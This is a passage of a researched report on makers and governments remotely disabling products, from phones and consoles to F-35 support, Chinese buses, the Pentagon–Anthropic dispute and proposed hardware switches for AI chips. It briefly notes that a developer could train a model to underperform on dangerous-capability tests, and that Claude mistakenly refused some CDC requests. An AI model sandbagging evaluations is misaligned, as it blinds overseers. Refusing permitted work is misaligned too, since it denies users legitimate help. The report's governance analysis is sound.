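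SB 962 applies Section 7908 to any government request to use the phone lock. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thought this was not enough. In a June 2014 letter opposing the bill, EFF (2014) argued that police or hackers could exploit a switch intended for owners, and that building one only the owner could use would be difficult. The law would require every handset to have a way to disable it, and Section 7908 would give the government a legal route to use it. Owners could opt out, but people rarely change default settings. The bill's registered supporters included BART and its police department, which is unlikely to have reassured critics.

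The objection is right that a court-order rule only limits a power. But Activation Lock is a poor tool for silencing a crowd, because police would have to identify the protesters' phones or accounts and persuade each manufacturer to lock them. BART did not need to disable any phones because it controlled the network equipment in its stations.

The FCC, the federal communications regulator, later considered a proposal that went much further, a process to make phones smuggled into prisons permanently unusable. CDT and EFF (2018), a joint filing by the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, distinguished this "hard" kill switch from a "soft" one that the owner can usually reverse. According to NPSTC's *CDT, EFF Express Concerns About Contraband Cellphone Proposals*, the groups objected that every phone would need a new vulnerability so that a few could be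 disabled, and that no judge would review the decision to disable a phone.

### Why the phone mandate lasted

California's law protects the owner from someone who has no right to the phone. Owners rarely notice the lock and can turn it off if they dislike it, whereas drivers can't turn off drunk-driving detection. If a phone locks by mistake, the owner can usually unlock it with a password, and emergency calls work in the meantime. NVIDIA rejects the comparison between phone locks and kill switches in chips because phone owners control the lock.

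Timing also helped. A suitable product was already on sale, so legislators did not have to wait for an invention, as NHTSA still does with alcohol sensors. The largest companies had already promised most of what the law required, so they had less reason to fight it. The rule also had a fixed date, so a boycott could not delay it as one had in New Jersey.

The law lets the owner reverse the lock, but the owner still depends on the manufacturer to do so. Apple's server checks the password, for example, so even an owner who knows it needs Apple to keep the service running and honour the request.

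## Consumer devices disabled by their makers

Phone theft locks serve the owner, but many manufacturers can also, for their own reasons, disable products they have sold. They gained this ability largely as a side effect of connecting products to the internet.

Some products need the maker's server to work, so the maker can disable them by shutting the server down, without sending a command. Others accept remote software updates, which can remove features as well as add them. Under Nintendo's console licence, for example, owners consent to automatic updates "with or without notice". Licence terms also give the maker legal permission to do this. A buyer owns the console, but its software is "licensed, not sold", according to terms quoted in BGR's *Yes, Nintendo Can Brick Your Switch 2*. The console does nothing without its software, so whoever sets the software's terms of use largely controls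 the console too.

### Revolv's home hub

The Revolv hub was a $299 device that let people control different brands of lights, locks, thermostats and sound systems from one phone app. It went on sale around September 2013 with a "lifetime subscription", according to *FTC's Revolv investigation*, a blog post by the law professor Aaron Perzanowski. The app communicated with the hub partly through Revolv's cloud service. Nest, a smart-home company owned by Google, bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub, but kept the service running.

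In late February 2016 Nest announced in the app and on Revolv's website that hubs would stop working on 15 May. In the notice, which The Next Web reprinted, Nest said it was putting all its effort into its own newer system and had no resources left for Revolv. It also told owners that the one-year warranty had expired on every hub.

The decision attracted little attention until 4 April, when an owner named Arlo Gilbert attacked it in an online post. Nest replied that it would consider compensation "on a case-by-case basis", according to Fortune (2016). Perzanowski writes that within a couple of weeks the company was offering full refunds. The service closed on 19 June, five weeks later than announced.

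Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, investigated whether the shutdown was lawful. In a closing letter that July, they told Nest that reasonable buyers would not expect a company to make their hubs unusable, and that doing so could cause buyers substantial harm they could not avoid (FTC, 2016). The staff recommended no action, partly because of the refunds and the "limited number of units sold", which they did not specify. They added that closing the case did not mean Nest had obeyed the law.

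Running the service cost Nest money, and the product no longer brought in sales. But the owners had paid for a working hub, and Nest at first expected them to bear the whole loss.

### Samsung's Galaxy Note7

Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note7 phone in autumn 2016 because it could overheat. According to IBTimes UK's *Samsung to kill surviving Note 7s with software update*, some of the supposedly fixed replacements also caught fire, and Samsung ended production.

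Samsung reported that US owners had returned more than 93 percent of the recalled phones by 9 December. It announced an update that would stop the rest from charging or working as mobile devices. The rollout would begin on 19 December and take up to 30 days. Samsung told owners to turn their phones off immediately and contact their carrier for a refund or exchange. It said that it and the carriers would send further notices.

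Verizon, the largest US carrier, at first refused to send the update, citing "the added risk this could pose" to customers who had no other phone, according to Fortune (2016). A week later Verizon (2016) agreed to send it, but only from 5 January, so that customers could reach their families and the emergency services during the holidays. It still told them to stop using the phone immediately, and mentioned that Samsung was offering a $100 incentive to buy another Samsung device.

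Both companies were trying to protect the phone's users. Samsung wanted to prevent fires, while Verizon feared that someone with a disabled phone would be unable to call for help. California's phone law addresses a similar worry by letting locked phones make emergency calls, but here that would have helped only until the battery ran out, because the disabled phones could not charge. Verizon's delay left a dangerous phone usable for 17 more days. Samsung could not decide the matter alone because it depended on Verizon to distribute the update.

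### Nintendo's penalty for tampering

In May 2025, before launching its Switch 2 games console, Nintendo changed its US user agreement to deter piracy. Fortune (2025) reported that the company may make a console "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if its owner bypasses or tampers with the protections on Nintendo's services. Nintendo emailed American users about the new agreement, which contained more than 100 edits, but Fortune suggested that most had probably not read it. According to TechRadar, the British version threatens only a user's digital software, not the console.

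An older kind of clause contains a warning to owners that unauthorised changes may stop a console from working after an update, which could happen by accident if the new software is incompatible with the modification. The 2025 agreement instead lets Nintendo disable the console deliberately.

Nintendo loses sales to piracy, so it has an obvious reason to want the power to disable consoles. But its console licence covers much more than piracy, including unauthorised accessories and any "existing or future" modification. Someone who bought a second-hand console might not know that a previous owner had modified it.

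The number of consoles Nintendo has permanently disabled is not publicly known. Wilson (2025), in *New Nintendo DRM bans consoles, makes users beg for forgiveness*, objects that the agreement also lets the company cut off games, security updates and internet access "at its sole discretion". Wilson wrote for the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns against software that restricts its users. A console barred from online services may still work offline, so a ban is usually less severe than bricking. In either case, Nintendo decides whether the owner has broken the rules and what the penalty is.

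### DJI removes its no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese drone maker, introduced geofencing in 2013. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and would not fly into them. Fortune (2015) described a revised version that let users with verified accounts temporarily unlock some of these areas. DJI was also working with a data company to add temporary restrictions, such as those around stadiums during events.

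In January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings (DJI, 2025). Owners received a pop-up notice in the flight app and had to accept the update. The app still alerts pilots near airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, but it no longer stops them from flying there, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. The change covered most of DJI's consumer and professional models, though the company did not say how many drones were affected. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

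DJI explained that aviation authorities hold the pilot responsible for a flight and had never required geofencing. DJI's maps also sometimes differed from those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A pilot who had received instant official approval to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. For emergency services, that delay was a wrongful shutdown, because the regulator had already allowed the flight.

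These are good reasons to drop the control, but DJI also claimed that geofencing had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement that drones would "by default, not fly into or take off in" sensitive places.

The timing added to the suspicion, because an unauthorised DJI drone had just hit a firefighting plane and the United States was considering a ban on DJI's products. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) cited the collision and questioned whether pilots could be trusted to follow the rules. DJI denied any political motive and said the European change had produced no evidence of greater risk.

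No regulator had required DJI to introduce the geofence, so the company was free to withdraw it. Regulators had preferred Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast an identifying signal. Similarly, Congress later turned from disabling AI chips to tracking them.

### Why the Note7 shutdown was easier to accept

The Note7 is limited evidence that people will let a maker disable their property if it is dangerous and they can get their money back. Most owners returned their phones before Samsung sent the update, so they accepted a recall, not a remote shutdown. Some of the others kept theirs even though airlines had banned the model.

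Still, Verizon objected to the risk of cutting people off and did not dispute that the phones should go out of use. The danger was immediate and extended to bystanders, such as other passengers on a plane. Owners could also check Samsung's explanation against news reports of fires.

Nest could not cite a safety risk to justify closing Revolv's service. The closure saved it money, and it wanted to concentrate on its own system, so owners had reason to think it was putting its interests ahead of theirs. Refunds removed much of the financial harm, but Nest offered them to everyone only after public complaints. Nintendo's clause likewise protects the company's sales, and an owner whose console is disabled as a penalty is unlikely to get a refund.

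DJI's reversal gave owners more freedom, but people still questioned its motives. A maker that can change a product after the sale has to persuade people that its stated reason for each change is the real one. Even if the maker has never misused this power, owners cannot be sure that it, or a company that later buys it, never will.

### How seldom makers disclose the length of support

Buyers could allow for this risk if they knew how long a product would work. In autumn 2024, FTC staff looked for that information on the web pages of 184 connected products in 64 categories, from light bulbs to blood glucose monitors. Their paper *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that 163 of the pages, or 89 percent, did not state how long the maker would provide software support.

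The staff then searched Google and found nothing for 124 of the products. With both methods, they found an answer for 64 products, about a third of the total. For 30 of these, the information was on the maker's website but not on the product's page.

Some of the support information was unreliable. Makers promised "lifetime" support on two product pages, but elsewhere on their sites the staff found that one product's support would end in 2028 and that the other's security updates had stopped in 2021. For another device, Google's AI-generated summary gave the battery life, three to six months, as the support period.

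The staff spent no more than three minutes on each search and did not open linked manuals, contracts or warranties. Some makers may therefore have disclosed more than the study found, though few shoppers would search more thoroughly. The staff drew many of the products from lists of recommended or tested models, and less prominent brands may disclose even less.

The study measured disclosure of software support, but a product does not always stop working when support ends. It may lose only its connected features, or keep working with security flaws that nobody will fix. Buyers usually cannot tell in advance which will happen.

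### Legal claims open to owners

An owner's simplest claim is that the maker broke a promise, either in a warranty or in the contract of sale. The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act requires sellers to make written warranties on consumer products costing more than $15 available before the sale, and the warranties must clearly describe what they cover. FTC staff think a maker may break this law by not disclosing how long it will provide updates. Consumers can sue under the act themselves, but warranties are often short. Revolv's warranty had expired on every hub before Nest announced the shutdown.

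A maker may also have deceived its customers. Under the FTC Act, a claim or omission is deceptive if it matters to buyers and is likely to mislead a reasonable person. Advertising a remote-control feature without disclosing a plan to end it in a year could meet that definition.

The FTC can also find a shutdown unfair, under the same test that the CFPB applied to lenders who wrongly disabled borrowers' cars. In the Revolv letter, FTC staff cited a 1980s case against Orkin, a pest-control company that sold "lifetime" protection for a fixed annual fee and then raised the fee. The FTC held that this was unfair, and an appeals court agreed. The comparison suggests that a maker risks the same finding if it promises lifetime service and then withdraws it when the promise becomes expensive.

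Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so owners who want to sue for deception or unfairness have to use state consumer-protection laws. They might also argue that a destructive update is a trespass against their property. But makers can reply that the owner agreed to updates, and licence terms make that a strong defence. A Nintendo customer would have to show that they had not broken the licence terms, or that a court should not enforce those terms. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover the price of a $299 hub, so most owners depend on regulators, class actions or bad publicity.

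### Bills to require notice or longer support

Consumer groups want legislatures to require disclosure. Consumer Reports' *The Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Law* (2025) proposes a model law under which makers would have to tell owners what features they will lose and what security risks they will face when support ends. In the group's December 2024 survey, 72 percent of Americans who had bought smart devices wanted makers to disclose how long support would last.

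A California bill that passed the state Senate would have required makers to support connected products for as long as buyers could reasonably expect, and to give notice before support ended. Existing law requires reasonable security features but does not make manufacturers disclose how long they will provide updates, according to an analysis by the state Assembly's privacy committee. According to CalMatters' *SB 898* (2026), an Assembly committee held the bill back in August 2026. Such a rule could have helped Revolv's customers, whose hubs all stopped working within three years of going on sale.

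New York considered a narrower bill requiring disclosure of how long support would last. The Senate's version is still in the Rules Committee (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S8507*, 2025), while the Assembly's had reached its final reading by May 2026 (FastDemocracy, *A 10132*, 2026). The Senate ended its session on 4 June without passing the bill. That day it passed a different bill, which requires makers to rate how easily people can repair their products (Lane, *NY sends repairability labeling bill to governor*, 2026).

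According to FastDemocracy's *An Act relative to consumer connected devices* (2026), a Massachusetts Senate committee approved a bill on connected devices in July 2026 and sent it to the budget committee, and the House put its version into a study order in August. A study order usually ends a bill's progress.

Attempts to keep video games playable have also failed so far. California's Protect Our Games Act passed the Assembly by 43 votes to 16 but stalled in a Senate committee in June 2026. LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026) lists four votes in favour, three against and four absences, so the bill lacked a majority of the committee's members. TechSpot's *Stop Killing Games lost its biggest battle despite 1.3 million signatures* reports that the European Commission declined the same month to propose a law against making games permanently unplayable, despite a petition with 1,294,188 verified signatures.

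Most of these proposals concern companies that stop supporting a product. They would do little for someone whose console Nintendo disabled as a penalty while still selling and updating the same model.

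## Equipment that a foreign supplier could switch off

A government that buys foreign equipment may have nobody to complain to if the supplier, or the state whose laws the supplier obeys, disables it, whereas the owner of a disabled console can at least complain to a regulator at home. The government may also need the equipment most during the kind of dispute that would give the other state a reason to disable it. This objection mostly doesn't apply to domestic cases such as phone locks and car interlocks.

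In two cases someone disabled equipment in another country, though apparently not on a government's orders. The larger fears are about equipment that nobody has shut down.

### Farm machinery taken from Ukraine

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership and shipped machinery more than 700 miles to Chechnya. CNN's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister) reports that the thieves could not use the machines because they had been locked remotely. CNN's source was an unnamed Ukrainian businessman. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the Ukrainian dealer, Agrotek, with disabling them. DW puts the haul at 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each.

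The lawful owner used the lock against a thief, as someone might lock a stolen phone. Other countries also saw that a command from abroad can disable imported machinery.

The case provides little evidence of how customers react to remote disabling, because the people with the disabled machines had not bought them. Russian farmers also had little chance to reject John Deere over the incident, because the company suspended shipments to Russia after the invasion and did not renew its dealership contracts there in November 2022.

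### Deye's solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a house uses. In November 2024, some American owners of inverters made by Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, found that their inverters had stopped working. The screen showed a message that the model was not permitted in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom, with a contact for each country, according to Borncity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*.

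Deye had an exclusive agreement with an American distributor. According to the Rossmann Group wiki, a consumer-advocacy site, Deye cited compliance concerns and disabled internet-connected units that it believed had entered the United States through unofficial channels, in effect geofencing them by sales territory.

The scale of the shutdown is unclear. Deye said that only "a few inverters" had displayed the message, according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*. Heise also reported that the shutdown affected Sol-Ark inverters, which contain Deye hardware and software, but Borncity published a correction saying that they were not affected.

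Deye seems to have been protecting a distribution deal and its position with regulators. But a company that can shut off power equipment in another country to enforce a sales agreement could also do so on its government's orders.

Rival manufacturers quickly tried to benefit. On 19 November EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), which develop inverters together for the American market, issued a statement about "unauthorized" shutdowns and promised customers transparency and reliable products. No sales figures show whether buyers switched. Deye did not try to win back the customers it had cut off. The warranty terms that Deye (2025) published the following April exclude its hybrid inverters sold and installed in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico or Mexico.

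Owners could try to protect themselves by keeping an inverter off the internet, but blocking only some of its connections may not work. In Germany, Deye had left a required safety relay out of some small inverters and later offered an external box to replace it. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that some systems without the box stopped supplying electricity after an automatic update. The update arrived even when owners had blocked a particular internet address with a firewall.

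### The F-35 and a switch that nobody has found

In March 2025, newspapers across Europe asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35, the American fighter jet that many of its allies fly. The United States had just cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and allies wondered what it might withhold from them.

No evidence of a kill switch emerged. Belgium's chief of defence said there was "no indication that this is possible", and the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block its jets by interfering with the electronics. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme said, "There is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*, on its website, includes the denial. All four had an interest in calming the public, and Belgium's statement is weaker than a finding that no switch exists.

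The denials also missed much of the worry. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an article from a military news site, argues that the United States could ground an ally's fleet simply by ending its support:

- **Parts and repairs.** Many components are sealed for export-control reasons, and only designated facilities may open them. Spare parts are scarce even in peacetime.
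- **Software.** An American-run computer network manages maintenance and loads data onto the jet before each mission.
- **Mission data.** These files describe enemy air defences and help the pilot choose a route that avoids detection. Partner countries pay for the American unit that programs them, but US policy does not let them run their own independent tests outside the United States.

Cutting off this support would be more like letting a licence expire than using a kill switch. An F-35 would still take off at first, but it would be easier to detect and shoot down, and fewer jets could fly as parts ran out.

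In 2019 the United States used its control over the F-35 programme to expel Turkey for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and blocked the delivery of jets that Turkey had paid for. Turkey continued developing its own fighter, which first flew in 2024.

Fortune (2025) reported that Portugal and Canada were publicly reconsidering their purchases of the jet in March 2025. Margaret Kosal, a former US defence official, told OPB (2025) that the unease signalled "a lack of confidence in the U.S." If she is right, a better technical assurance about the jet would not have removed that unease.

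Some countries had wanted more local control long before. Israel is the only operator to have negotiated the right to fly outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance. Britain asked for a laboratory where it could reprogram the mission data itself, but the United States refused in 2009, according to a post by the aviation writer Bill Sweetman that TWZ quotes.

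Giving up the F-35 is very expensive for a country that already depends on it. Justin Bronk, an air-power researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without it. He also thought the F-35 was the wrong thing to focus on, since a country that relies on American satellites, targeting and munitions would be in trouble whichever jet it flew. In March 2025 Lockheed still expected about 600 F-35s to be based in Europe by 2035.

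### Chinese-made buses in Oslo

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding county, tested the risk on two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. It examined the buses' connections inside a mountain, where they were isolated from outside signals.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive software updates remotely, and that the manufacturer could reach the controls for its battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could therefore, "in theory", stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus did not carry this risk because it could not receive software updates remotely. The cameras on the Yutong bus had no internet connection, so they could not send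 images out of the bus.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". It said it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that these affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the vehicle's controls, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. Ruter's finding about the connection is more persuasive than a general denial because Ruter examined an actual bus. But a connection to the power controls does not prove that Yutong has built a way to stop the bus, and Ruter did not accuse it of trying.

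Ruter kept the buses, which it could isolate fairly easily because all outside communication with their critical systems ran through one connection. It began building firewalls and a mechanism to delay incoming updates until its staff could inspect them, and it tightened the security requirements for future purchases. In a statement that Bus-News carried, Ruter said it preferred this to "shutting out technology based on fear". Norway's transport ministry told Ruter that it wanted to work together on the problem.

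This remedy may not work on newer buses. Ruter compares the electronics in its current buses to those of a 2016 car and expects later models to be more integrated, which would make them harder to isolate. It therefore wants national rules soon.

### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

Officials reportedly found a remote off switch for chipmaking equipment reassuring. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the smallest features on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC is its biggest EUV customer.

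In 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC "have ways to disable the world's most sophisticated chip-making machines" if China invades Taiwan. Two of those people said ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, a reprint of the story, adds that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

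Nobody has publicly demonstrated the claimed capability or explained how it works. Its stated purpose is to deny the machines to an invader, much as Agrotek denied its harvesters to the Russian army. TSMC would presumably want that too. But the same switch would let ASML, or a Dutch government able to give ASML orders, stop TSMC's production in peacetime, and TSMC could not avoid this risk by buying from someone else.

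### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can fear even a domestic supplier's influence. Anthropic, an American company, makes the AI model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its contracts barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

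In March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from sensitive military systems. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations.

Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, rejected this in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company also cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude. To update the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had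 backdoor access and argued mainly that it could not trust the company. Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a parallel case under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld Claude's exclusion, holding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a national-security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority thought that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*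 (2026). The majority thus accepted that a vendor's influence over how its model behaves can be a security concern.

A model trained to refuse certain requests is closer to an interlock than to a remote disable, because the restriction is built into the product. In 2025, Claude mistakenly refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could reasonably object to depending on that call, even if Anthropic could not switch anything off.

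Anthropic's lawyer replied at the appeal hearing that a government unhappy with a product can decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought a company's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" fell outside the risks the law covers, ABC News reported. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree.

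The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors were available. But the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Parts of the government evidently still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying a newer one, Mythos.

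Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. No government can compel a supplier in another country this way.

### What a switch costs the seller

The buyers' reactions depended heavily on whether they could get something comparable elsewhere.

| Equipment | What the evidence supports | Comparable alternative | Buyers' reaction |
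|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machinery in Ukraine | The dealer reportedly locked stolen machines | Yes | None to observe, since the users were thieves |
| Deye inverters | The maker disabled some units | Yes | Unknown; rivals appealed to worried owners |
| F-35 | No switch found, but heavy reliance on US support | None soon | Two allies reconsidered; Israel had already secured local control |
| Yutong buses | The maker could stop a bus in theory | Yes | Ruter stayed and added local control |
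| EUV machines | Unnamed sources say a remote switch exists | None | TSMC declined to comment |
| Claude at the Pentagon | No remote access, but limits on use | Yes | The Pentagon left; other agencies took a newer model |

The Pentagon is the only government buyer in these cases that clearly left a supplier, and that supplier, Anthropic, had no remote switch. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Much of that threatened loss came from the designation and its effect on other customers, so it doesn't measure what a switch alone would cost a supplier.

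The F-35 case suggests that a seller with no close competitor can keep most of its customers, at least for some years, even if they fear it could switch off their equipment. Those customers still have a reason to fund alternatives, which take a long time to develop but could eventually cost the seller far more than a few cancelled orders. Chinese officials, who questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible backdoors in its AI chips, were already trying to build up domestic suppliers.

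Ruter's compromise let it keep the buses it wanted and required little of Yutong. The compromise worked because nobody needed the remote connection to restrain Ruter, whereas a chip control aimed at smugglers would have to restrain the buyer.

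## How an AI chip could be disabled

A smuggler can keep a chip offline, so it might never receive a command to switch off like the one OnStar sends to a stolen car. Most designs therefore require the chip to get regular permission to keep running, as Intoxalock's interlocks required recalibration.

### Offline licensing

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licensing scheme with three parts. A licence states how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when the allowance is used up. The scheme is "offline" because the chip needs no live connection. The chip's owner can request a licence by email and load it by hand.

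Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, works out a minimal version. Each licence gives the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs it with a secret key. The chip stores the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. The process runs as follows:

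1. At start-up, the chip confirms that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. It looks for a licence with its own ID, a genuine signature and a higher number than any licence it has already used, so that no licence works twice.
3. If it finds one, it records the number, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally. If not, it reports an error and does no computing.
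4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 1.41 billion cycles a second, the speed of NVIDIA's A100, would use that up in about eight days. If the chip is turned off, any unused cycles are lost.

CNAS describes licensing as predictable for the user. It says it does not advocate a power to shut chips down at will, and that the scheme does not imply one. The description is true of a single licence, which keeps working once the chip has accepted it. But a regulator that issues licences every eight days could stop any chip in little more than a week by withholding the next one, unless the owner had saved some up. Shorter licences would let the regulator stop chips sooner, which brings the scheme closer to a kill switch.

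Some researchers want regulators to be able to halt AI development by withholding chip licences. Petrie suggests that regulators could do this widely if a new AI model turned out to be very dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies. A buyer who accepted licences to prevent smuggling would therefore also be accepting a way to halt AI development.

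Ansari describes a RAND proposal to cut a chip without a licence to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping it completely. RAND compares this with Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock extra features in a processor. Intel's product shows that a commercial chip can enforce licences, but its customers pay to add features and do not risk losing the whole processor.

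Petrie does not specify which regulator would issue licences, but thinks the chipmaker should not, because it might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. The chipmaker would still have considerable power, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and whoever can sign new firmware can change whose licences the chip accepts.

The main advantage of this version is that it might work on chips already in use. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware update could reach them within a year, starting with a proof of concept in about three months. Public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100 has the necessary security features. In 2021 NVIDIA restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. That was probably harder, because the chips had to recognise a particular kind of work.

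However, owners would have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. That might persuade a cloud company, but a smuggler who already has the chips would have no reason to comply.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

To break a firmware lock, an attacker has to defeat it at only a few points. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block performs a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, only while it has authorisation. If the blocks stop, the chip's results become useless. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they perform.

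To renew its authorisation, a block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls with every operation.

The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

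- 10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5 percent of the chip

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget, because experience with smartcards suggests that protecting such circuits takes extra space. But even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5 percent of the transistors, so size is unlikely to prevent this design.

Issuing the licences could be a bigger burden. In one calculation, Petrie assumes two licences per block per day. At that rate, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. Computers could issue the licences automatically, but every chip would depend on the service issuing them.

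Because the design fails closed, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences on a storage device. The longer duration would not help after a power cut, because each block's allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts. If the issuer lost every copy of its signing keys, all the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie also recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places.

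The public keys are part of the circuit, so nobody can change who controls the switch after the chip is made. This protects against someone taking over the switch later, but it also means that a buyer who falls out with the switch holder cannot transfer control to someone else. The design can only be built into new chips, and it has no working prototype.

### A guarantee processor

Another approach puts the control in a separate processor. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes in or out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that this processor needs a reliable clock, a secure source of random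 numbers and enough speed to do its checks.

Because the processor can monitor the chip's activity, it can enforce narrower rules than a simple lock. It could require a licence only for very large computations, for example, or stop a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are hard to make reliable, because a developer could train a model to underperform on them.

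The processor might also have to install a firmware update about every three months, and would block the chip if it missed one. This requirement fails closed, but gives much more warning than an eight-day licence would. Whoever controls the rules could shorten the interval between updates.

When the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the chip's secret keys and, if the designers choose, destroys the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This would brick the chip, but nobody could do it remotely, because the designers keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor.

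Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could hold the switch. An owner who controlled the rules could use the processor only to prove facts to others, such as how much computing went into a model. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so that rival governments can check it for hidden controls.

Of these designs, only this one has a reported prototype. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that developers demonstrated an early version in November 2024, the same month that projects on the design received about $4 million. It also says that the technology was not ready for use and that no such projects were still active when the post appeared. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the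 extra processor would slow the chip. A firmware update could not add the enclosure or the processor to chips already in use.

### Geofencing

Researchers prefer to locate a chip with timed signals rather than GPS, which DJI's drones used, because GPS is easier to fake. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working if it cannot show that it is close to a trusted server.

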